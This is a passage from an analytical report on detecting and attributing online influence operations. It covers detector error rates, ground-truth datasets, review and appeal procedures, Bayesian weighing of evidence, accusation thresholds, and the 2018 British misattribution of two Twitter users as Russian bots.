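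A detector's usefulness depends on the share of fake accounts in the group it checks. If investigators run a detector with a 2 percent false-positive rate on a small group they already have good reason to suspect, and one account in five is fake, 92 percent of the accounts it flags will be fake. If they run it on everyone who used a hashtag, most of the people it flags will probably be innocent.

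False positives also inflate the apparent size of an operation. In the first example, the detector flags 2,176 accounts, nearly 11 times the true number of fakes. If there were no operation, it would still flag 2,000.

The 2 percent is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some groups. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts belong to people who joined the platform for the protest, and the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of them because their accounts are new. These newcomers would receive 1,000 of the 1,996 false flags, although they make up only a tenth of the crowd.

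## Testing and limiting detection tools before they are used on a movement

A single accuracy figure can hide much higher error rates for some groups, such as people new to a protest. Before using a detection tool on a movement, a team should test it on people like the movement's members. The team should also decide in advance how much the results will count, because that is harder to do fairly after seeing who was flagged.

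### Where the right answers come from

To measure a detector's errors, a team needs accounts whose true status it already knows, which researchers call ground truth. Most researchers get it from takedowns, treating the accounts a platform removed as fakes and comparing them with accounts it left alone. This tests the detector against the platform's judgment, so if the platform removed a real activist by mistake, the detector gets credit for flagging that activist. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that takedown labels are incomplete and biased toward what platforms can already detect.

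Takedowns may also leave researchers with little to study. *Beyond Content* (2026) started with 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Of these, 797 had no visible activity by the time the researchers looked, and another 48 had too little to analyze. The data on the remaining 99 accounts run from 2015 to 2018, years before operators had chatbots.

Many studies of Twitter use a collection that Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) describe in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. It contains data on 26 campaigns that Twitter attributed to 16 state actors, and on about 303,000 control accounts. The controls are accounts that used a campaign's hashtags on the same days as the campaign did. The researchers saved up to 100 of each control account's posts from those days.

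These controls are more useful than random users, but Seckin and colleagues list several problems. The records of operation accounts include their whole history, sometimes years, while a typical control covers a much shorter period, so a detector could learn to tell long records from short ones. Popular hashtags also bring in unusually active users and some spammers. If a detector correctly identifies a cryptocurrency spam ring among the controls, the test counts that as a false alarm. Pantè and colleagues, who used the same collection, add that hashtags sometimes produce a control group that is too broad or too narrow.

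In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) tested a method on nine of these campaigns. Their software looks for accounts that have more retweets, hashtags and links in common than their activity and the items' popularity would explain. It needs at least ten posts of the relevant kind to judge an account. About half of the 9,822 operation accounts had enough data, but only 3.5 percent of the 141,980 controls did, probably in part because their histories were so short. The final test therefore had about as many fake accounts as real ones. The real users were unusually active, and few ordinary protesters would have posted enough to qualify.

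The best version of the method ranked a random operation account above a random control 75 percent of the time on average. The figure was close to 100 percent for a Venezuelan campaign but 34 percent for an Iranian one, in which the controls looked more coordinated than the operation. A team that tested the method only on the Venezuelan campaign would not have seen this failure.

### Testing on genuine activists

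A team testing a detection tool could ask unions, churches and campaign groups on each side of a dispute for volunteers who will confirm that they run their own accounts, because hashtag users are a poor substitute for organized activists. The sample should include people who joined last week, people who post translations and people who have a chatbot edit their posts. It should also include a group that has just run a scripted campaign. Elmas and colleagues, for example, found a Quaker lobby's ceasefire appeal among the groups they identified as coordinated.

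Activists who fear exposure are unlikely to volunteer, so the sample will contain too few people with good reasons to hide their identities. An operator might volunteer, so the team should ask organizers to vouch for volunteers they have met in person.

The team should keep some of these accounts for a final test and not use them to adjust the tool, or the results will look too good. Ariyarathne and colleagues, for example, tried ten settings of their classifier and reported the highest score. This probably raised the score only slightly, but an investigator facing a new campaign has no correct labels to use in choosing the best setting.

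### What invented campaigns can show

Researchers can also create ground truth by inventing campaigns, because they know which accounts belong to each one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote 20 campaigns for TeleTwin, varying the wording, timing, size, links and news conditions, and generated each campaign three times.

Inserting invented campaigns into real messages is a good way to learn which evasions defeat a tool. In one such test, the quietest campaigns used ten invented channels, each posting one campaign message a day. An analyst who checked the ten channels that the meaning-based detector ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, at most one of the invented channels.

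The false positives in this test are less certain, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted all the real channels as genuine and nobody knows whether some of them belong to influence operations. The invented channels also had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use old accounts.

Their simulation of Telegram is a weaker test. When war broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the region's conflicts as on a typical day the week before. The simulated channels posted only 2.2 times as much, although they followed the daily rise and fall fairly well over three months. The simulated posts were also too uniform for any detector to work, so a team can't use such a simulation to estimate how often a tool will wrongly flag real people.

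### How many genuine accounts are enough

Suppose a detector flags none of 300 genuine accounts. If its false-positive rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.0099. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. With no false positives, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of accounts tested.

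| Genuine accounts tested, with none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Wrong flags at that rate among 10,000 activists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

A single wrong flag among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. If 200 of 100,000 accounts are fake, a tool needs a false-positive rate below about 0.18 percent. To establish that, a team would have to test about 1,660 genuine accounts without an error.

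The calculation is valid only if the accounts are a random sample of the people the team will examine and the errors are independent. Testing the tool on three hundred members of one union branch who all post the same text would reveal little about its errors on anyone else.

### Errors by group

The team also needs separate false-positive rates for each language, dialect, country and political side. This takes many more accounts, because 300 accounts split among ten groups leave only 30 in each.

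Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured errors this way for a quiet campaign in which each channel restated the message in its own style. When set to catch 80 percent of the invented channels, the meaning-based detector also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones. It flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording instead flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels during the June war and 8 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones. The group most often wrongly flagged can therefore depend on the tool and on the news.

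The sample included only eight Israeli channels, so the result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent. The researchers assigned the political labels themselves, and some channels might dispute theirs.

### Checking what a score means

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of fakes, so that about 80 percent of accounts scoring 0.8 are fake. Calibration depends on the share of accounts that are fake. In a test with equal numbers of fakes and real users, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that nine fakes have that score for every real person who does. In a movement where 200 of 100,000 accounts are fake, an account with the same score would have only a 1.8 percent probability of being fake, so a team that read 0.9 as the probability would be wrong about almost everyone it flagged.

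Silva and colleagues warn that their method's scores are not calibrated. They also show why raw similarity can mislead. Two pairs of accounts in their Cuban data had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 percent of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that use hundreds of hashtags inevitably overlap.

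The team should repeat all these tests when AI models change. TeleTwin's invented campaigns came from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, so a detector that catches them may still miss text from current models. Genuine users adopt new AI tools too, so the team needs new samples from real people as well as new fakes.

### Limiting what the tool can decide

Developers should keep opinions and topics out of the features a detector uses, so that it can't learn to treat an unpopular view as a sign of fakery. Ariyarathne and colleagues' method comes close to this, because it records details such as whether a post contains a link or a picture, but not what the post is about.

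Only testing by group will reveal whether a detector treats groups equally. Removing opinions from its inputs does not guarantee this, because other features can stand in for them. Posting hours partly reveal a person's country, and account age can reveal who joined for the protest. The detectors in the TeleTwin tests had no political labels, yet they made more errors on some sides, partly because certain channels relay the same news agencies and so resemble each other.

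A tool should also be able to return no score when it has too little data. The minimum in Silva and colleagues' method has this effect, whereas Botometer would score an account with a single tweet. Clustering software has a similar defect, since it finds groups even in random data. The detection limits that Iannucci and colleagues worked out partly solve this, because a team can use them to estimate beforehand whether an operation of the expected size would be detectable. If it wouldn't be, the team shouldn't run the search.

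If a tool doesn't score accounts with too few posts, operators can avoid scrutiny by using many new accounts that each post very little. Some users of the tool may also treat "no score" as suspicious. The team should report how many accounts went unscored and in which groups, so that readers don't mistake them for cleared accounts.

Scores are best used to decide which accounts to examine first. Elmas and colleagues simulated a platform acting on a simple ranking instead. In their data on the Israel-Hamas war, 178 coordinated accounts had retweeted 12 misleading posts 237 times. If moderators had known which posts were misleading, removing the nine accounts that retweeted them most would have eliminated 18.6 percent of those retweets, including all the coordinated retweets of five of the posts.

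The researchers then ranked accounts by how often they had retweeted any of 191 widely shared posts, misleading or not. Removing the top 30 accounts on this list would not have fully suppressed any of the misleading posts. The ranking had mostly picked out people who frequently promoted advocacy.

### Reviewing the evidence before the score

Human review protects people only if reviewers form their own judgment. Psychologists have documented "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, among pilots and radiologists. Those findings don't show how strongly it affects investigators of influence operations, but even a modest effect would matter.

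Suppose a detector has flagged 180 fakes and 1,996 real people. If careful reviewers confirm 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the real people, the confirmed accounts include 162 fakes and about 200 real people. If seeing a high score makes the reviewers wrongly confirm 30 percent of the real people, the number of real people rises to about 600, and only 21 percent of the confirmed accounts are fake. The reviewers may do even worse, because whatever misled the software, such as a new account with a stock photo, may mislead them too.

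It is better to show reviewers each account's posts, history and connections without the score, and to mix in accounts that the tool did not flag. Reviewers write down their judgment and the best innocent explanation before they see the score, and the team records whether they change their minds afterward. The team can occasionally attach a false high score to an account it knows to be genuine, to measure how much reviewers defer to the score. This procedure takes time, so a team under pressure to publish will be tempted to skip it.

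Reviewers who check only what a tool flags can't find what it missed. Elmas and colleagues used the language model GPT 5.2 to classify the 191 widely shared posts, and one of the researchers compared the 12 labeled misleading with outside fact-checks. That was a sound way to catch false alarms, but it would not have revealed any misleading posts among the other 179. Checking a random sample of those would have given some idea of how many the model missed.

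### Logs, audits and limits on use

For every search, the team should log who ran it and why, which accounts it covered, the version of the tool, the cutoff and what happened to the accounts it flagged. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an analyst tried five cutoffs and reported only the one that flagged the most accounts as fake. An outside auditor should be able to inspect the logs and run the tool on accounts the auditor chooses, because logs don't help if only the analysts who wrote them read them. The auditor should not depend on the team for future contracts or data.

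A tool with the same error rate for every political side can still be unfair if an agency uses it on only one. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a search of 10,000 of a government's opponents would wrongly flag about 200 people, while none of the government's supporters would be flagged if nobody searched them. Someone outside the investigating team should therefore approve any search of a political group, based on specific evidence of an operation. A protest's rapid growth would not be enough. A ministry targeted by a protest should not be able to search the protesters' accounts at will.

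Even a search that flags nobody can produce a list of people who took part in a protest. Antonakaki and Ioannidis limited this risk by studying public broadcast channels and collecting nothing about individual subscribers. Seckin and colleagues replaced account names with irreversible codes and removed locations from the data they published. Those data still include the text of posts, so someone could try to identify who wrote a post by searching for a distinctive sentence from it.

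Privacy also conflicts with auditing, because an auditor needs records that a cautious team would prefer to delete. A team could compromise by keeping a log of each search, quickly deleting data on unflagged people, and keeping detailed evidence only for accounts it acted on. An auditor could still test the tool on volunteers' accounts.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

People who lose their accounts need to know what the platform thinks they did. Someone accused only of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" can do little more than deny it. But if the platform says that twelve accounts logged in from one laptop, the accused may be able to explain that the laptop belongs to the campaign office. Platforms have reason to withhold such details, since people running influence campaigns would use them to avoid detection, so an independent reviewer may need to see evidence that the accused cannot.

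The EU's Digital Services Act provides for much of this. Article 17 requires a platform that suspends an account to state its reasons, including the facts it relied on and any use of automated tools. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding.

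The Act applies to online platforms of any size, with stricter rules for those the European Commission designates because at least 10 percent of the EU's population uses them each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to that group and designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The outside appeal is for users of online platforms, so it may not be available to a person whom OpenAI bans from ChatGPT during a takedown.

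Eleven certified bodies now hear these appeals, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees were meant to improve quality but now encourage quantity.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, as Glismann (2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. Outside review therefore catches real mistakes, but the total is not an error rate for suspensions, because the centre also hears complaints that platforms removed too little and because people choose which cases to bring. It also doesn't show how many of the appeals, if any, came from people whom a platform had mistaken for part of an influence operation.

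The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but is still developing. It examines problems with which decisions users can appeal, how platforms and appeal bodies exchange information, whether platforms tell users about the option, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out their decisions. The exchange of information is especially important for accusations of coordination, because an appeal body that can't see login records has to judge mainly from the posts, which may look the same whether the account is genuine or fake.

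Complaining to Meta itself should soon become easier. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and complaints on Facebook and Instagram legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). But unjustified account suspensions remain a problem, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

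These rights concern what a platform does to an account, so they don't oblige a ministry or research group to correct a public accusation. Successful appeals can still help prevent later mistakes if platforms add the restored accounts to the set of genuine accounts they use to test detection tools. Platforms should check those accounts first, because campaign operators can appeal too. They also shouldn't assume that everyone who doesn't appeal is guilty, since a protester may prefer losing an account to sending a platform proof of identity.

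## Combining the evidence and setting the threshold for an accusation

By the end of an investigation, a team usually has several clues of very different quality, such as a detector's score, a shared server, a slogan that resembles a ministry's, and another organization's report. The team has to estimate from these clues how likely an accusation is to be true, and decide how likely it should be before anyone acts on it.

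### Rival explanations

A clue supports an accusation only if it would be less likely under some other explanation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, makes this a rule. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to identify signs that would change their judgment. For a suspicious network, the list should include at least these six explanations:

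| Explanation | Why it can look like a state operation | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| State operation | | Instructions, payments or advance knowledge of official statements |
| Contractor with a private client | Fake accounts, foreign offices, regular working hours | Invoices; unrelated campaigns run from the same accounts |
| Commercial spammer | Large batches of accounts copying political posts | Links to shops, ads or scams; topics that follow whatever is popular |
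| Domestic campaign | False names and central direction | Close interest in minor local contests |
| False flag | Clues that point to a foreign government | The clues are easy to plant, and records the operator can't edit contradict them |
| Sincere activists | Shared slogans, schedules and AI-edited text | Organizers who have met the members; activity that predates the campaign |

Several of these can be true of the same protest, since a state can hire a contractor and both can imitate sincere activists. It is therefore better to ask "Who directs these thirty accounts?" than "Is this protest foreign?"

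Language models can help a team think of explanations it has missed. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 988 unfinished investigations from research papers, accident reports and similar documents, then asked 15 models for hypotheses. An AI judge ranked the hypotheses from three of the models above those taken from the original documents. Structured analytic techniques had mixed effects, depending on the model. None of the cases concerned influence operations, so the result supports asking a model for ideas but not letting it choose among them.

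### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for comparing explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, and remove items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. They then add up only the negative ratings and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

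To stop analysts from collecting support for a favorite theory, the method counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, but this can give odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins because it has less evidence against it, although almost nothing supports it. In attribution, this rule would favor the false-flag explanation, since hardly any evidence counts against it when a skilled impostor could have planted nearly any clue.

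The method also has no step for considering how common each explanation is. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results can differ from those of probability theory when the starting probabilities are far from equal. This is a serious defect here because sincere activists are far more common than state operations.

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to use it just after training and half to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it. Those who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that the method's supporters expect. The four probabilities should have added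 up to 100 percent, but their total averaged 177 percent with the method and 154 percent without it.

The method did make analysts much better at judging which clues were useful. An investigator could therefore use the table to decide what evidence to look for next, and get the probabilities some other way.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Much of the gain from averaging came from random errors canceling out, but averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes. Averaging the answers of a small group achieved most of the reduction in error, so even a small team can benefit if its members write down their estimates separately before discussing them.

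### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between them. To combine several pieces of evidence, the team converts its starting probability into odds and multiplies the odds by each ratio.

Suppose that 5 percent of networks like the one under investigation turn out to be state-directed. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The team has three items of evidence:

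- The accounts' messages match a foreign ministry's public position, with a ratio of 1.5.
- A security firm has named the ministry as responsible, with a ratio of 4.
- An operator asked a chatbot to polish a weekly report addressed to the ministry, with a ratio of 20.

Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 × 4 × 20 = 120. The new odds are 120 to 19, a probability of 120 / 139, or about 86 percent.

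The team then learns that the security firm named the ministry only because it had seen the same weekly report. The firm's finding adds no evidence, so the team lowers the finding's ratio from 4 to 1. The odds are now 30 to 19, a probability of about 61 percent. If the firm also had evidence of its own, the ratio would be between 1 and 4.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items of evidence are independent under each explanation. For example, if the ministry is not responsible, seeing the weekly report should not make it more likely that the firm would name the ministry.

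The Ukrainian corruption case shows how easily analysts can count the same evidence twice. Smith and colleagues based their high confidence partly on "multiple, independent evidence classes". But their matrix lists simultaneous posting as technical evidence and coordinated posting as behavioral evidence, and these entries aren't independent because both draw on the same bursts of Telegram reposts. They also used the similarity to Kremlin narratives twice, first to select the incidents and then as contextual evidence.

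### When there is more than one rival

A campaign that is not state-directed could have several explanations, and a clue can be strong evidence against one of them but no evidence against another. Suppose a team initially assigns a 5 percent probability to a state operation, 15 percent to a contractor with a private client, and 80 percent to sincere activists. It then finds that all the accounts log in from one office abroad. The team estimates that this would be true of half of state operations and half of contractor campaigns, but only one in 200 activist campaigns.

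| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of the clue | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State operation | 5% | 50% | 0.025 | 24% |
| Private contractor | 15% | 50% | 0.075 | 72% |
| Sincere activists | 80% | 0.5% | 0.004 | 4% |

Each new probability is its product divided by the sum of all three, 0.104. The clue is 100 times more likely if a state ran the campaign than if activists did, and it nearly rules the activists out. But the probability of state direction is only 24 percent, because the clue fits a private contractor equally well. An investigator who had compared only a state operation with real activists would have accused a government.

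The starting probabilities also have a large effect. *ARCANE* (2026), which describes a system for recognizing repeat cyberattackers, gives every candidate the same starting probability. If a team did that with the six explanations in the first table, a state operation would start at 17 percent instead of 5. The evidence in the earlier example would then raise that to 86 percent, even without the security firm's finding.

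Such a system can choose only among the candidates on its list, and a list of known attackers doesn't include sincere activists. The evidence may not be enough to tell even known attackers apart. In tests with ten candidates, no result from *CLOUDBURST* (2026), another system for attributing cyberattacks, exceeded about 52 percent, short of its 85 percent target.

### Where the numbers come from

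Some likelihood ratios can be measured. If a detector catches 90 percent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 / 2 = 45 for membership in an operation. If 60 percent of known state operations and 40 percent of comparable genuine movements repeat a government's position, repeating it has a ratio of 1.5. A starting probability can come from data on earlier cases, such as Pamment and Smith's count of the culprits that platforms named, although such data include only operations that someone caught.

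Leaked work reports are too rare for anyone to measure how often they are misleading, so the ratio of 20 in the example is a guess. Without the security firm's finding, a ratio of 5 for the report would give a probability of 28 percent, and a ratio of 100 would give 89 percent. If a team publishes only the 61 percent that a ratio of 20 gives, readers can't see this uncertainty.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows how far such guesses can diverge. In its example, a researcher studies whether a country's elites helped an authoritarian leader take power. Nine of the researcher's 12 observations, including a secret memo, support the theory that they did, and three support a rival theory. The researcher assigns a ratio of 50 to the memo and 5 to each of the other observations, in favor of whichever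 theory it supports, which gives a combined ratio of 156,250. A colleague who agrees about which theory each observation supports, but uses 2 for the memo and 1.5 for the rest, gets about 15.

López and colleagues propose counting the observations on each side instead of guessing how strong each one is. They assume that most of the evidence a researcher could have found would favor the correct theory. From the counts, they calculate one ratio that treats both theories alike and another that gives the rival the benefit of the doubt. They recommend accepting a theory only if the first ratio is at least 20 and the second is above 1. A theory with nine observations for it and three against barely passes, with ratios of about 21 and 2.7. They also recommend testing how much bias would change the conclusion.

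Counting makes the assumptions visible, but it works poorly for influence operations. Unless the team adds weights, a bank transfer counts the same as a matching slogan, and ten articles based on one leak could count as ten observations. It is better for a team to estimate a range for each ratio, explain where the range comes from, and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

Forensic guidance quoted in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) is stricter. Under it, experts should give at least the order of magnitude of the likelihood ratio and choose their words to fit the ratio, rather than the reverse. Experts who don't do this should say that they are not reporting the value of the evidence. Few attributions would meet this standard, but an investigator could at least write "we can't estimate how often innocent groups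 would show this pattern".

### How probable is probable enough

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *C_false* the harm from a false accusation, and *C_missed* the harm from a missed operation that an accusation would have prevented.

- If the team accuses, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C_false*.
- If it does not, the expected harm is *p* × *C_missed*.

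Accusing is better when its expected harm, (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, is less than the expected harm of not accusing, *p* × *C_missed*. This happens when *p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_missed*). If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed operation, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent, so neither 86 nor 61 percent would be enough to accuse.

The threshold should account for harm to everyone affected, not just the accuser, or it will be too low. Estimates of *C_missed* can also be too high, since an accusation may not stop the operation. Palmertz warns that operators may take public exposure as a sign that their campaign is working and put more resources into it.

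Courts set different standards of proof for similar reasons. In most civil cases, a claim must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This 50 percent threshold makes sense if a false finding and a missed one are equally bad. American courts require "clear and convincing evidence" for some graver decisions, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. This standard has no official percentage, but a threshold of 75 percent would mean treating a false finding as three times as bad as a missed one. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally refuse to express as a number. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the formula, that ratio gives a threshold of 91 percent.

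Smith and colleagues give the balance of probability as an example of a standard that analysts rely on. This standard is too low for publicly accusing a government or a movement. People named in an attribution often first learn of it from the news, whereas defendants in court can usually see and challenge the evidence before the verdict.

### Different thresholds for different claims

A single threshold for every claim and every response would be either too strict for monitoring or too lax for sanctions. The cost ratios in this table are only illustrations, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

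| Action | What has to be true | Cost of a false accusation relative to a missed operation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor public posts internally | The accounts may be fake or under common direction | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Remove accounts, with a quick appeal | The accounts hide who runs them | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Publicly name a government | The government directs the operation | 9 to 1 | 90% |
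| Impose sanctions | The sanctioned people took part for that government | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Say that a movement depends on the operation | The movement would otherwise be much smaller or not exist | 49 to 1 | 98% |

The last threshold is the highest because that accusation discredits the whole movement. Claims about location, AI use and effect each need their own threshold, depending on how people will use the claim. Saying that an account used AI may do little harm if campaigners commonly use it too, but the claim is serious if a platform removes accounts for it. Even monitoring does some harm, particularly if a government is watching its opponents, so a low threshold for monitoring doesn't justify secretly collecting private data.

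The threshold applies to the whole accusation. Suppose a team writes that a group of accounts use fake identities, are under common direction, are run from abroad and are directed by a state. If each claim is 90 percent probable given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. A team that checks each claim separately against a 90 percent threshold could therefore publish a sentence that has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong somewhere.

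Large takedowns have a similar problem. If a platform removes 300 accounts that each have a 90 percent probability of being fake, about 30 of them will belong to genuine users. The platform can be nearly certain that the network exists and still be unsure whether many of the accounts belong to it.

Smith and colleagues suggest matching the response to the state's role, with a diplomatic protest if the state shaped the operation and sanctions or legal action if it fully controlled it. That is sensible, but it only addresses how serious the conduct was, and the team also needs to consider how probable the finding is. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that governments sometimes withhold well-supported attributions for political reasons and publish weaker ones. A government that sets its thresholds before it knows who is responsible will find it harder to demand less proof against a rival than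 against an ally.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability of 61 percent could come from extensive records that point both ways or from a single anonymous tip. Intelligence agencies therefore distinguish likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are.

ODNI defines seven grades of likelihood, including "unlikely" for 20 to 45 percent, "likely" for 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 percent. Confidence levels have no percentages and can depend on the quantity and quality of sources and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

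Even the people who invented the distinction have had trouble with it. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and published in 2024, American agencies used confidence levels without clear definitions in 2002, when they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but still didn't define the term. One analyst complained that agencies were trying to express "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

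The two scales are related, however, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. The paper gives a sensible example in which analysts say an invasion is probable and have moderate confidence in that judgment. It calls a second example nonsensical because the analysts say an invasion is almost certain but have low confidence.

In their January 2026 report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Smith and colleagues nevertheless put likelihood and confidence on one scale:

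| Score | Likelihood | Confidence on the same row |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Almost certainly not true | Very low |
| 20–39 | Unlikely | Low |
| 40–59 | Even chance | Moderate |
| 60–79 | Likely | High |
| 80–100 | Very likely or almost certain | Very high |

They credit the likelihood terms to Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst, but the National Intelligence University paper notes that Kent's 1964 paper didn't discuss confidence. They credit the confidence grades partly to Microsoft's attribution model, but Microsoft defines only high, moderate and low confidence, bases these grades mainly on the quality of the information, and gives no percentages.

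Readers of the combined scale could mistake strong evidence of innocence for weak evidence. Suppose a platform has complete login and payment records for a protest group and finds only a 10 percent probability of foreign direction. The platform should have high confidence in this judgment, but the table's label for 10 percent is "very low confidence". A minister could then say that investigators had been unable to rule out foreign control.

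The opposite mistake is also possible. If a few unverified clues made state direction 65 percent likely, the rating under the table would be "high confidence", and a reader who knows Microsoft's definition would think the evidence was good. Smith and colleagues also don't follow their own table. They rate the Ukrainian attribution "high (>80% likelihood)", but in the table anything from 80 up is "very high".

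Both likelihood and confidence matter to a decision. The threshold formula uses likelihood, but when confidence is low, the estimate could change a lot as more evidence arrives. If further investigation would be quick and an accusation would be hard to undo, waiting may be better even when the estimate is above the threshold.

### Acting before the proof is complete

High thresholds can prevent investigators from publishing anything until an operation has finished. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution is retrospective. The websites that attacked La France Insoumise appeared only weeks before the municipal elections, and a finding about who paid for them would have been of little use to voters after the vote. High thresholds also favor skilled operators, who leave less evidence.

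ODNI's standards support this objection. They require analysts to deliver their work in time for people to act on it and not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

An investigator can still make a smaller claim before the evidence meets the high threshold for naming a government. A platform can remove accounts for using false identities without knowing who runs them. It can also warn a movement's organizers privately that someone may be impersonating their members, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Viginum made a limited claim of this kind when it said that BlackCore was probably responsible but did not identify the client.

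Governments have done the same in more serious cases. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, the British prime minister told Parliament within days that it was "highly likely" Russia was responsible. The government named two Russian military intelligence officers as the attackers six months later.

Early claims are still risky because politicians and journalists often exaggerate them. A finding that thirty accounts hid who runs them can become, within a day, a claim that foreign bots are behind the protest. Investigators who make an early announcement should therefore identify the accounts involved and state that they have made no finding about a government or the rest of the movement.

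## Misattributions and the step at which each went wrong

Some public accusations were wrong from the start. In other cases, investigators were right about a set of accounts, but somebody later drew wrong conclusions about the real people around those accounts.

### The British "bots" who were people

In April 2018 British officials briefed selected journalists on Russian disinformation about the Skripal poisoning and a chemical attack in Syria. The officials reported a 4,000 percent increase and named two Twitter accounts, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl. According to STV News' *Kremlin trolls 'ups cyber campaign against Britain'*, government analysts had counted 1,300 tweets from @Ian56789, known as Ian56, between April 7 and 19, and put their reach at 23 million users. Some newspapers called both accounts bots.

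The Twitter account Ian56 did look suspicious. Al-bab's *How "Ian56" keeps the false flags flying on Twitter* (2018) points out that its profile picture showed a fashion model, and that it averaged 65 tweets a day and staunchly defended Russia. Polygraph, a fact-checking project of the US government broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), had already examined the account. VOA's *Doing the Kremlin's Work* cited experts who thought a Russian troll had invented Ian56.

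Sky News then found the man behind the account, a Briton named Ian Shilling. The owner of @Partisangirl posted a video of herself, and her account had Twitter's verification badge.

Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots* reported that government sources now confirmed that neither account was a bot. The sources insisted that they had never called them bots, only suspicious and part of a broader disinformation campaign. News Sniffer (2018), a site that records edits to news articles, shows that an earlier version of the Guardian's article introduced Ian56 as "one bot" and that the Guardian replaced "bot" with "account" on April 27.

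If the officials' version is right, journalists added the word "bot". Even without that word, the accusation that Shilling was part of a campaign implies common direction, and the officials offered no public evidence that Shilling had a connection to anyone in Russia. According to Mother Jones, the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo still described Ian56 as "a systematic pro-Kremlin troll" after Shilling came forward. That may be a fair description of the posts, which included conspiracy theories about September 11, but it doesn't establish whether anyone had asked Shilling to write them.

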